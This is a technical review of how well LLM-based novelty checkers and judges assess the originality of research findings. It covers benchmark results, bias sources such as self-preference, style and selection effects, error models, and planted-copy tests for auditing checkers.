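The largest comparison is of hypotheses, which are closer to findings than research questions are. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They gave 26 language models each paper's puzzle and background, without its hypotheses, and asked for new ones. They then sent five of the new hypotheses to each paper's authors, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. These covered novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the hypothesis.

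Three judges rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension. A correlation of 0.35 means one set of ratings accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. The judges' ratings bunched in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 on a scale from 1 to 9.

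Bao and colleagues also tested whether the judges could identify which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. The table gives the share of correct answers on 5,000 pairs.

| Judge | From separate ratings | From direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |

The 30% figure is lower than guessing would give, probably because of ties. A judge that gives nearly everything the same rating often fails to pick a winner, and the test counts that as a wrong answer. Direct comparison avoids ties, but the answers changed when the researchers rephrased the question in logically equivalent ways. Simpler measures, such as the share of new word sequences or the embedding distance between a hypothesis and its background, scored near 50%.

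Training on the scientists' own ratings helped. Bao and colleagues adapted a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, to give each hypothesis a score s. The training assumes that a scientist rates hypothesis A above hypothesis B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

and adjusts the scores to fit the observed preferences, with extra weight for large differences in rating. On novelty, the resulting model was right for 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science. Three leading models trained on general human preferences scored between 47% and 51%.

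The size of these gains depends on which models are compared. A single version trained on all fields reached 62% to 63%, hardly better than the 61% o4-mini reached by direct comparison. The version specialised for chemistry, which had few ratings, reached 60%.

It is also unclear how much the trained model would help find known results. It predicts how novel a hypothesis will seem to a related paper's author, and these authors gave lower novelty ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own. A hypothesis that a different group had published years ago could still have seemed new to them. The model doesn't search the literature, so it can't correct for this.

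### Grades and comments from peer reviewers

Peer reviews are a cheaper source of expert judgements. Schopf and Färber's benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Language models mostly gave these ideas middle grades. Disagreement between reviewers can't explain much of the models' failure to match their ratings, because the benchmark includes only papers whose reviewers' novelty ratings differed by at most one point.

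The best models were off by an average of 0.93 grades on a five-point scale. Given the grades in the test set, a program that gave every idea a 3 would have been off by only 0.86, though Schopf and Färber regard errors of about one grade as relatively small. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, evidently gave a 4 to almost everything, since its results are nearly identical to those of a program that always answers 4.

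The models failed to recognize any of the ideas that reviewers considered entirely known, and they underrated nearly all the highly innovative ones. For someone screening a system's findings, the first error matters more because it lets known work through.

The models' written explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the points reviewers had made about what was already known, and less than 1% of its own points of this kind lacked support in the supplied papers. Another language model, GPT-4.1, made these counts. A model can evidently list the right earlier work and still call the idea somewhat novel, so a well-sourced explanation is not good evidence that its score is right.

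Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, compared written comments instead of grades. They took 1,684 papers from the language-processing conference EMNLP 2023 and gave models the sentences in which the authors described what was new. The models wrote positive, neutral and negative comments on novelty. One of the four measures compares the mix of comments with the reviewers':

correctness = 1 − ½(|p₁ − t₁| + |p₂ − t₂| + |p₃ − t₃|),

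where the p values are the shares of the model's comments in the three classes and the t values are the reviewers' shares.

GPT-4o scored 0.70 on this measure, and SEA-S, a model trained on peer reviews, scored 0.72. GPT-4o wrote fewer negative comments than the reviewers and more neutral ones, while SEA-S wrote many more negative comments and fewer positive ones. The measure does not take into account what the comments are about, so a model could match the reviewers' proportions while praising the wrong things. On a separate measure of content, GPT-4o's comments closely matched only 23% of the reviewers' points, and SEA-S's comments matched 26%.

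NovBench probably contains few papers that repeat known work, because most of its papers had been accepted. The models also saw only the authors' own account of what was new. Another NovBench measure, relevance, rewards comments that stay close to that account. Human reviewers scored lower on relevance than most of the general-purpose models did.

### Checking ratings against later papers

Ideas can also be checked against later publications, without expert ratings. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had the language model Llama 3.3 70B generate 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half the ideas, the model could retrieve papers published before June 2023, and for the rest it worked from the topic alone. Jiang compared each idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea scored well if its abstract-level embedding was very close to that of a highly cited paper or one from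 a leading conference. It scored zero if no paper was close enough.

Of the ideas written with retrieval, 81% matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of those written without it. A separate judge, Qwen3-32B, nevertheless rated the ideas written without retrieval as more novel, at 7.11 out of 10 against 6.68. Among the ideas written with retrieval, those rated more novel tended to score lower on later impact (rank correlation −0.29). For the ideas written without retrieval, the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

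Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Some examples support this, such as a broad game-theoretic framework for AI alignment that the judge gave 8 out of 10 but that matched no later paper. But a good judge of novelty could produce the same negative correlation. Researchers keep publishing on established topics, so an idea that was already known in 2023 will often resemble papers from 2024, while an idea that nobody had thought of may resemble none. Whether an idea matches a later paper is therefore poor evidence of whether it was new.

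The dates are also a problem, because the generating model's training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period that was supposed to come after it. Jiang describes this interval as a safety margin, but the model could have seen some of the later papers. HindSight therefore shows that judged novelty and later impact differ, but it provides little evidence on whether the novelty ratings were too high.

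### A more favourable result

Automated assessments did much better in a test by Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*. Their system takes a submitted paper, collects the works it cites and others found by keyword search, then narrows these to 20. GPT-4.1 then summarises the surrounding research, compares each claimed contribution with it and writes a short assessment. The test used 182 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, 50 of them accepted. The table shows how often each system's conclusion on novelty agreed with a reviewer's, and how often it was clearly more or less favourable.

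| Source of the assessment | Same conclusion | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afzal and colleagues' system | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| DeepReviewer | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenReviewer | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| Scideator's novelty classifier | 22.4% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Another human reviewer | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |

(The rows fall short of 100%, presumably because the last two columns count only shifts to or from a positive view.)

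The system agreed with reviewers more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. When it differed from them, it was more favourable about five times as often as it was less favourable. OpenReviewer and Scideator's classifier, by contrast, tended to be less favourable.

Agreement may well be lower on other papers, because Afzal and colleagues designed their prompt after studying the reviews of the same 182 papers. With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 agreed with the reviewers 24.7% of the time, and changing only the prompt raised this to 71.5%. GPT-4.1 also rewrote the reviewers' scattered remarks as coherent assessments and decided whether each pair of conclusions agreed, so its biases may have influenced every stage. Three PhD students compared assessments in pairs. They preferred the system's to a human reviewer's in 36% of cases and called 41% ties. This suggests the assessments were good,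 but the students did not check whether the papers were new.

### Human papers and generated outputs

The 75% figure may not apply to the output of an AI research system, even if it is right for conference papers. People who know the area choose a submitted paper's references. When Afzal and colleagues left out these citations and relied on keyword search, only 32% of the ten top-ranked papers stayed the same. An AI system's finding may have no references, or none from the relevant field.

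As with the ICLR 2026 labels, reviewers who say a paper isn't novel enough often mean that the advance is too small to publish, not that an earlier source already reported it.

A checker's measured accuracy also depends on how much of the work it is tested on is already known. Researchers seldom submit something they know to be published, and only 75 of RINoBench's 1,381 ideas, about 5%, had the lowest grade. Suppose a checker rejects 20% of known outputs and 5% of new ones. Its verdicts are right 91% of the time if 5% of the outputs are known, but only 57.5% of the time if half are.

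Finally, a test that contains only human-written papers can't show whether an automated scorer prefers machine-written text. RQ-Bench would show such a preference because it compares the two directly.

### When experts disagree

The two experts in RQ-Bench chose the same outcome in 60% of cases. Given how often each expert chose each of the three outcomes, they would have agreed in 49% of cases by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.21. Bao and colleagues examined 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better overall.

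Disagreement of this size limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose each reviewer gives the correct yes-or-no verdict with probability a, and that their errors are independent. Two reviewers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If two reviewers agree 62.8% of the time, as in Afzal and colleagues' test, a is about 0.75. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a reviewer only about 75% of the time. Afzal and colleagues' system also reached about 75%, but this doesn't show that it was nearly perfect, because its errors were strongly skewed in one direction and sharing a model with the scoring procedure may have raised its agreement. Reviewers also make some of the same mistakes, so each is right less often than the formula suggests.

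An expert may also rate the same idea differently at different times. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 57 researchers repeatedly rate one unchanging idea alongside AI-generated ones, and report that the researchers' judgements shifted.

Some reviewers disagree about novelty because they focus on different parts of a paper. Half the reviewers of one ICLR paper looked at its method and the others at its application, and they reached opposite conclusions. Other disagreements arise because some reviewers know about earlier work that others don't. Reviewers of a protein design paper who knew the field's history recognised earlier work on a recombination technique that others had thought was new. Averaging their scores would make the technique look moderately novel, although a single earlier source is enough to show that it isn't new.

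### Low agreement and upward error

An automated judge can disagree with experts often without overstating how new a system's outputs are. Suppose experts class 50 outputs as known and 50 as new, and two automated judges assess the same outputs.

| | Known outputs passed | New outputs rejected | Agreement with experts | Outputs called new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 15 | 15 | 70% | 50% |
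| Checker B | 30 | 0 | 70% | 80% |

Checker A makes many mistakes but gets the total number of new findings right, while Checker B would lead the system's owner to report 80 new findings instead of 50. Correlations don't show this difference either, because adding two points to all of an automated judge's ratings doesn't change their correlation with the experts' ratings.

RQ-Bench shows both problems. An expert and an automated judge agreed in 22% to 40% of cases, hardly more than chance (kappas of 0.03 to 0.06). The judges also favoured the generated questions overall, while the experts favoured the authors' questions.

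The scientists' survey mainly shows low agreement. The judges may also have scored too high, since their average ratings were mostly above the middle of the scale, while the scientists' were near it. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar error when models judge whether a research plan is sound. They tested 12 models on 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions and found a pervasive bias towards optimism compared with the reviewers' scores.

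If an automated judge ranks outputs well but scores them all too high, its owner can compare a sample of its scores with expert verdicts and raise the cut-off. No cut-off can separate known outputs from new ones if the judge gives nearly all of them a 4.

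## Why automated scores run too high

Most errors in a novelty check make a system's output look newer than it is. The check catches a known finding only if the reference set contains its prior source, retrieval returns that source and the judge recognises it. If any of these steps fails, the known finding passes as new. The checker can also reject a new finding by mistake, but there are fewer ways for that to happen.

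### An error model

Let π be the share of a system's findings that are truly new, r the coverage of the reference set, d the chance that the checker detects a prior source that is in the set, and f the false alarm rate. Retrieval and the judge both affect d, and the catch rate is rd. The share of findings that pass is

π(1 − f) + (1 − π)(1 − rd).

The first term counts new findings and the second counts known ones. Suppose a system produces 1,000 findings, with π = 0.2, r = 0.7, d = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

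| | Findings | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| New | 200 | 190 |
| Known, source in the reference set | 560 | 56 |
| Known, source missing | 240 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 486 |

The system's owner would report 48.6% of the findings as new, although only 20% are. Of the findings that passed, only 39% are new.

Missing sources are a bigger problem here than the judge, accounting for 240 of the 296 known findings that passed. A judge that never overlooked a source would still pass 430 findings, 44% of them new. With full coverage and the original judge, 270 would pass, 70% of them new.

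In the next table, coverage and the share of truly new findings vary, while d and f stay the same. Each cell gives the share of findings that pass and, in brackets, the share of passing findings that are new.

| Coverage | 5% truly new | 20% truly new | 50% truly new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% (8%) | 63% (30%) | 75% (63%) |
| 70% | 40% (12%) | 49% (39%) | 66% (72%) |
| 90% | 23% (21%) | 34% (56%) | 57% (83%) |
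| 100% | 14% (33%) | 27% (70%) | 53% (90%) |

At 70% coverage, 37% of findings would pass even if the system never produced anything new. The check also understates differences between systems. One system in the table produces ten times as many new findings as another, but at 70% coverage its reported share of new findings is only 1.7 times as high.

The model assumes that the checker never rejects a known finding for the wrong reason. If false alarms also rejected 5% of the known findings with missing sources, 12 fewer would pass. The model also keeps d fixed as coverage rises, but the sources that a better reference set adds are probably obscure ones, which the checker will detect less often. The real gain from better coverage is therefore likely to be smaller than in the table.

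### The prior source is missing

Liu and colleagues' test with disguised papers shows how much a novelty check depends on which papers are in its reference set. When they removed the originals from the set, CLAIMNOV's rejections fell from 367 of 380 proposals to 18. None of the 362 proposals it then failed to reject was new to science.

Test settings can unintentionally exclude sources. In one test, the judge with unlimited searches could search only arXiv papers from before March 2025, about six months before the deadline for the submissions it was judging. Sternlicht and colleagues, who ran the test, chose that date to keep out the submissions' own preprints, but it hid any competing work from those six months. They also told the judge to ignore any paper that seemed to be the submission itself. This makes sense when the test ideas come from real papers, but in ordinary use it would make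 the judge discard an earlier source because it closely matched the finding.

A benchmark can also hide the problem by leaving out the cases where it occurs. Schopf and Färber gave their judges the papers that each submission cited, about 25 on average. They kept an idea only if a language model could trace every argument in the reviewers' combined justification to the idea itself or to one of those papers. This filter removes cases where a reviewer knew of earlier work that the submission didn't cite, which is where a judge limited to the citations would be most likely to go wrong.

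If someone later finds the prior source, this cause is easy to confirm by checking that the source was missing from the reference set and that adding it changes the verdict to known. Before then, a warning sign is that the passing outputs cluster in topics the reference set covers poorly, such as those whose literature is mostly old or in foreign languages. Unpublished work is the extreme case, since no reference set can contain it.

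### A failed search counts as proof

An AI judge can switch from a right answer to a wrong one after a search, as GPT-5.4 did with ChemoSense in Sternlicht and colleagues' test. The five abstracts it read were a poor basis for overriding what it had learned about the field in training.

The AI Scientist has this inference built into its search loop. When Beel and colleagues tested it on recommendation algorithms, it labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including ten it had generated and two the researchers had supplied as examples. Besides micro-batching, at least three of the ideas were established techniques: adaptive learning rates, hybrid matrix factorisation and e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by testing a model on fewer subsets of the data.

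Keyword matching, which Beel and colleagues blame, can't fully explain why the system judged e-fold cross-validation to be new. Semantic Scholar listed earlier papers that used that exact name, so a keyword search for it should have found them. The system probably either searched for something else or misjudged the results. It also didn't cite the earlier work when it later wrote a paper on the idea. Twelve ideas on one topic are a small sample, and some may have been new to recommendation algorithms even if the techniques were old. The system doesn't call everything novel, since it occasionally rejected ideas in earlier trials.

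Grading scales can also inflate novelty scores. On Schopf and Färber's five-point scale, the lowest grade requires that "all aspects already exist in prior work". If the judge can't find one of the aspects in the supplied papers, it has to give at least a 2, even if that aspect is a standard technique that nobody thought worth citing.

Some judges hardly use the search results. Liu and Zhai tested RAG-Novelty, in which a language model rates a paper after reading about similar ones. On 200 conference papers with very high or very low novelty scores, its ratings correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai replaced each paper's search results with those for a random other paper, the correlation was 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation practically disappeared. The model was apparently judging the general quality of the title and abstract,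 so a well-written account of an old finding could get a high rating whatever the search returned.

One test for both faults is to take a finding that the checker correctly rejected and replace the retrieved papers with papers from an unrelated field. A careful checker would either name the earlier source from memory or say that it cannot tell from these papers whether the finding is new. If the checker calls the finding new, it is treating a failed search as proof of novelty. If it repeats its original explanation without naming a source, it probably was not relying on the retrieved papers.

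### Different wording hides a match

The novelty filter in AutoResearchClaw, an automated research system, compares words, and it caught only 85 (22%) of Liu and colleagues' 380 disguised papers. The disguises were designed to defeat this kind of filter, and no more than 2% of a disguised paper's six-word sequences could appear in the original. The mildest disguises only changed the voice of the text, while the heaviest started from a different theory and made the numbers less specific.

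Most of the checks that used a language model caught at least 338 of the same 380 proposals, so rewording is a fairly small problem once a capable judge is given the source. It is likely to matter more during retrieval, when the system has to find the source among millions of other documents. If retrieval returns the source 70% of the time and the judge then recognises it 97% of the time, d falls from 0.9 to 0.68. In the example with 1,000 findings, about 420 known findings would then pass instead of 296, and only 31% of the passing findings would be new.

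AI-generated findings are particularly prone to this problem because a language model that learned a result in training will usually restate it in its own words, without the name specialists use.

If a search missed a prior source because of wording, the source is in the searched collection, and restating the finding in the source's vocabulary retrieves it. When no prior source is known, one can search with several restatements of the finding and compare the results. If these searches return mostly different papers, retrieval depends heavily on wording, and a passed novelty check is less trustworthy.

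### The judge lacks specialist knowledge

The study behind Shahid and colleagues' Idea Novelty Checker gives some idea of how often the retrieved papers are not enough to judge an idea's novelty. Two researchers judged 51 ideas in the first round (κ = 0.64). They later judged 17 of them again using only the supplied papers, because outside knowledge had influenced their verdicts on at least a third of the ideas. In four of the eight second-round disagreements, one researcher had overlooked a detail in a paper.

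An expert who remembers an earlier source will usually rate an idea as less novel, although an expert can also recognize that a similar-looking paper did something else. The researchers in this study had to set such knowledge aside, and the checker's examples and test labels came from the study. The checker can therefore agree well with those labels without having that knowledge.

Some of what specialists know was never published. Bao and colleagues point out that scientists often file away failed investigations. If several laboratories have looked for an effect and found nothing, people in the field may know this from conversations. A system that then reports that the effect is absent would seem to have a new finding, because no document shows that it was already known.

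Telling a judge to think like a specialist doesn't reliably improve its novelty judgements. Bao and colleagues gave their judges a persona based on the scientist's own ideas. This helped in most settings, but it made novelty judgements less accurate where the persona and the retrieved papers gave conflicting signals about what was new.

An automated judge can score a finding's novelty too high because it lacks knowledge that an expert has. This shows when both read the same papers, the judge accepts the finding as new, and the expert rejects it for a reason that none of the papers contains. If their disagreements mostly disappear once the expert has to ignore outside knowledge, the judge is probably reading the papers well enough but lacks that knowledge.

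### The judge favours text like its own

The idea that language models favour their own output predates most novelty checkers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces it to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported a "self-enhancement" bias in language models that judged chatbot answers. Later researchers found that judges also favour models from their own family, even after adjusting for the quality of the answers. Without that adjustment, a judge could seem biased when it preferred its own answer because that answer was better.

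The size of the bias depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge showed some self-preference in its rankings. A GPT model called Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing ones. Yet it gave those answers unusually low scores compared with other judges' scores, with a bias of −0.75 on a scale from 0 to 5.

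Other evidence suggests that self-preference depends on style or on knowing who the author is. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints. Models had picked these sets from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had picked a set. It came back when a label named the judge as the author, whether or not the label was true.

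None of these three studies concerns novelty. Sternlicht and colleagues' results are more relevant because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the generated ideas in their main test and was also one of the judges. The table shows how often each judge preferred the more novel idea in a pair, counting ties as half right.

| Judge | Both ideas human | One idea by Sonnet 4.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
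| Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2% | 57.1% | −23.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 72.1% | −9.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 88.0% | +5.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0% | 66.6% | −20.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.4% | 77.3% | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 80.5% | −4.9 |

Sonnet 4.5 lost the most accuracy when one of the ideas was its own, as expected from self-preference. But GPT-5.1, from a different company, lost nearly as much, and Opus 4.6, from the same company, improved. When Sonnet 4.5 judged ideas one at a time, it did better on the set with its own ideas (macro-F1 of 69.1) than on the all-human set (60.7). The novel papers were the same in both sets, so it was presumably stricter with its own ideas than with unoriginal human papers.

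Two other results count against strict self-preference. In Sinhahajari and colleagues' RQ-Bench scores, both judges rated GPT-5.5's questions above those from their own model. Sonnet 4.6 wrote Liu and colleagues' disguised proposals and also gave CLAIMNOV's final verdicts, yet it rejected 97% of the proposals when it could see the originals.

A shared preference for a certain style of writing fits these results better. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from conference papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims or stressing how novel the idea was. Others removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw. Judges scored the version with more substance higher only 50.4% of the time. They scored a sound idea in plain language above a weak one in persuasive language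 55.4% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so figures near 50% do not mean that the judges were guessing. Giving the judges a description of each text's style raised the two figures to 75.9% and 89.9%.

This is good evidence that presentation affects how judges evaluate ideas, but weaker evidence about novelty, because removing an idea's substance does not make it less novel.

To test for this effect, a model from another family can rewrite all outputs, human and machine, in the same plain style and without claims of novelty. If scores then fall more for machine-written outputs than for human-written ones, style was raising the machine-written outputs' scores. If two judges from different families each rate their own family's outputs as most novel, self-preference is the more likely explanation.

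### Selecting the highest scores

Scores can be right on average and still be too high for the outputs people see, if those outputs were chosen for their high scores. An output can score high because it is unusually new or because its novelty was overestimated, and both are probably true of the output with the highest score.

Suppose that true novelty and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that each score is their sum. If the standard deviation of true novelty is one unit, the standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41 units. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 units. True novelty accounts for half the variance in scores, so on average it accounts for half of this lead, or about 1.8 units. The other half is scoring error, so the top score overstates the output's novelty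 by about 1.8 units on average.

Generating more candidates produces a better winner, but it also increases the overstatement. The best of 1,000 outputs would score 4.6 units above average, but we would expect it to be only 2.3 units better than average. Selection achieves less when the judge is less accurate. In Bao and colleagues' survey, the highest correlation between any judge's ratings and the scientists' ratings was 0.35. If a judge's ratings had that correlation with true novelty, picking the best of 100 would gain only about 0.35 × 2.5 ≈ 0.9 units.

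Selection also can't remove errors that many outputs share. In the example with 1,000 findings, the checker can't distinguish the 240 known findings with missing sources from the 190 new ones. Even if it ranked every other known finding below these 430, only about 44% of the top-ranked findings would be new.

Systems that revise an output until it passes also select for the checker's errors. Suppose a system rewords a known finding after each rejection, the prior source is in the reference set, and the checker detects it 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that some version passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, within five attempts and 65% within ten. The errors may well be less independent than this. Still, only the version that passed is likely to appear in the final report.

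A selection effect shows up as a drop in scores when a judge that played no part in the selection rescores the chosen outputs. In the equal-variance example, a second judge with the same accuracy but independent errors would put the winner about 1.8 units above average instead of 3.5. Rescoring with the first judge removes only the error that varies from call to call. Comparisons between the best of several machine outputs and a single human one, as in RQ-Bench, also need correcting for selection.

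### When scores run too low

The reported share of new findings is too low when the checker rejects more new findings than it passes known ones, that is, when

πf > (1 − π)(1 − rd).

With the rates in the example (r = 0.7, d = 0.9 and f = 0.05), this happens only if more than 88% of the findings are truly new. A batch that specialists had already screened might reach that level, but the raw output of an automated system probably would not.

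A stricter checker starts to undercount new findings when a much smaller share of the findings are truly new. If it rejects 95% of known findings but also half of the new ones, it undercounts whenever more than 9% are truly new. For example, if 200 of 1,000 findings are new, it would pass 100 of them and 40 known ones, so it would report 14% as new instead of 20%.

These high false alarm rates come partly from the errors already described, such as rejecting a whole output over one known claim or dismissing a new combination because its parts are known. A finding may also count as its own prior source if its owner has posted it online and the search returns that copy.

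Rerunning the check without the document that the checker named as the prior source helps identify unjustified rejections. If the checker still rejects the finding and names another paper that shares only the finding's topic, it is probably reacting to the topic. One filter, from an idea generator by Si and colleagues, rejected all 380 disguised papers when the originals were available and still rejected 359 after Liu and colleagues removed the originals.

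## Testing a novelty checker on cases with known answers

Expert ratings are an awkward standard for testing a novelty checker, because they mix novelty with quality. Liu and Zhai tested RAG-Novelty on 200 papers, 100 that experts had scored high for novelty and 100 that they had scored low. The conference had accepted 88 of the high-scoring papers and rejected 99 of the low-scoring ones, so a checker that merely recognised good papers would have seemed to measure novelty. The alternative is to build test cases whose correct verdict follows from how they were made.

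### Building the cases

| Test case | What the tester does | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Planted copy | Rewords a published paper and keeps the original in the reference set | Known |
| Source removal | Runs the same copy again without the original | New relative to the set |
| Later-published idea | Takes an idea that researchers published only after the reference set ends | New |
| Spliced proposal | Adds one known contribution to a new idea | New overall, with one known part |

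The first two tests use the same copy, so its style and quality can't explain a change in the verdict. The papers should also have been published after the judge's training cut-off.

Ideas known to be new are harder to obtain, since nobody can prove that an idea appears nowhere in the literature. Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared each idea's contributions with the eight nearest papers from before a cut-off date and the eight nearest from after it. This gave 400 ideas that seemed absent from the earlier papers and present in the later ones. Jiang matched ideas only to later papers, but an idea that matches a later paper may also match an earlier one.

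Liu and colleagues made the planted copies by disguising 100 papers in four ways each, and they report their main results for 380 of the 400 copies. They also made 100 spliced proposals and reworded 160 conference papers for which a reviewer had disputed one contribution by citing an earlier work. The right verdict on a disputed paper is less clear, but if the conference accepted it anyway, a checker that rejects the whole paper is probably giving the disputed contribution too much weight.

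### Informedness and the source-removal difference

A checker's *informedness* is its catch rate minus its false alarm rate:

J = c − f.

Informedness is the share of known outputs that a checker rejects minus the share of new outputs that it rejects. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, such as one that rejects everything (1 − 1) or nothing (0 − 0). A negative value means that the checker rejects new outputs at a higher rate than known ones. Unlike accuracy, informedness does not change with the share of test cases that are already known.

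J weights missed known findings and false alarms equally, which may not suit the user. Suppose one checker catches 60% of known findings and falsely flags 10% of new ones, while another catches 95% and falsely flags 45%. Both have J = 0.5. Given 800 known findings and 200 new ones, the first would pass 320 known and 180 new findings as new, and the second would pass 40 known and 110 new. Someone announcing discoveries should prefer the second, while someone filtering early ideas might prefer the first.

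The source-removal difference is the share of planted copies rejected with the source present minus the share rejected without it. It measures how much the rejections depend on the source. The table gives both measures for the checks in the audit. All but one of the checks used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

| Check | Copies caught (of 380) | Rejected without source (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected | Informedness | Source-removal difference |
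|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| The AI Scientist, second version* | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| ResearchAgent* | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| ScholarEval* | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AutoResearchClaw (compares words only) | 85 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
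| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| CLAIMNOV | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Liu and colleagues had to supply a decision rule for the checks marked with an asterisk, and the results depend heavily on that rule. ResearchAgent's judge rates originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or below as a rejection. ScholarEval compares an idea with each retrieved paper and averages the results, and the researchers rejected an idea if the average was zero or negative. The average was never that low, so ScholarEval's row is all zeros. With the best cut-off for the same test data, it would have caught 359 copies and rejected 29.5% of the later-published ideas, for an informedness of 0.65. That figure is flattering because the cut-off was chosen using the test data, but it shows that the zeros don't measure how well ScholarEval can separate copies from later-published ideas.

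CLAIMNOV's lead over CoI-Agent is too small to show that it is the better checker. Of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms, 14 were on ideas with the same starting paper, so they carry less information than 15 independent errors would. When Liu and colleagues accounted for this clustering, the difference between the two checkers was not statistically significant. Smaller tests have the same problem, because four disguised versions of one paper are not four independent cases. Even if a checker raised no false alarms on 50 independent new ideas, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%.

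The two checks differ more on the spliced and disputed proposals. CoI-Agent, the existing check, passed 76 of the 100 spliced proposals, while CLAIMNOV passed 91. Nearly all the underlying ideas had passed before the splicing, so the added contribution caused most of the rejections. The AI Scientist's first version passed only 18, and Si and colleagues' filter passed none. Of the 62 disputed papers the conference had accepted, the filter rejected 81%, The AI Scientist 53%, CoI-Agent 10% and CLAIMNOV 3%.

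### Rejecting too much

Automated checks can also underestimate novelty. Four of the eight checks in the table rejected between 39% and 99% of the ideas that researchers went on to publish. The AI Scientist was one of the four, although it had labelled all 12 ideas as novel in Beel and colleagues' test.

The rejection rate of Si and colleagues' filter varies even more. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, report that the filter removes only about 1% of proposals in ordinary use. In the audit, it rejected 96% of the later-published ideas. The filter compares a proposal with retrieved papers one at a time and discards it if any paper matches. It makes ten comparisons per proposal in ordinary use and made five in the audit. If the comparisons were independent, these rejection rates would imply a match in about 0.1% of comparisons in ordinary use and about 47% in the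 audit.

Part of the difference probably comes from the search. In ordinary use, a badly worded query may return irrelevant papers or nothing. Liu and colleagues' audit redirected each search to a fixed set of papers on the topic and ranked them by embedding similarity, so even a poor query returned closely related papers. The judge also differed. Gupta and Pruthi describe the filter as using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than the audit's judge. Because the audit changed both the search and the judge, we can't tell how much each contributed.

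A test with unrelated papers would miss this kind of error. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026), a report on a system that proposes research problems and hypotheses, describes such a test. Its judge, OpenAI's o3, compared hypotheses with papers from other subfields and wrongly reported a match in 1 of 103 pairs. Even that error was debatable, because both texts were about filtering bad documents out of search results. The low rate suggests that gross errors are rare, but a checker in use mostly handles papers retrieved for their similarity.

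Whether a check overestimates or underestimates novelty therefore seems to depend heavily on what its search returns. The same procedure can pass known work after a poor search and reject new work when given a list of close papers. When most findings in the raw output are already known, missed sources can still outweigh false alarms, as in the error model above. But improving retrieval without retesting the judge may replace missed sources with false alarms.

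### The source was within easy reach

The audit did not test coverage and hardly tested retrieval, because the source was always among the 20 papers in each set. An ordinary keyword ranking put the source first for all 347 copies on which Liu and colleagues tried it, despite the disguises. When they enlarged the sets to about 200 papers, CLAIMNOV caught 141 of 160 copies, down from 154. Most of the drop came from the 40 most heavily disguised copies, of which it caught 28 instead of 35.

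Gupta and Pruthi ran an earlier planted-copy test that did include a search. They had GPT-4o reword 480 papers, 40 on each of 12 topics, and gave the copies to two judges under three conditions.

| Judge | Given the source | Searching Semantic Scholar | From memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% | 32.7% |

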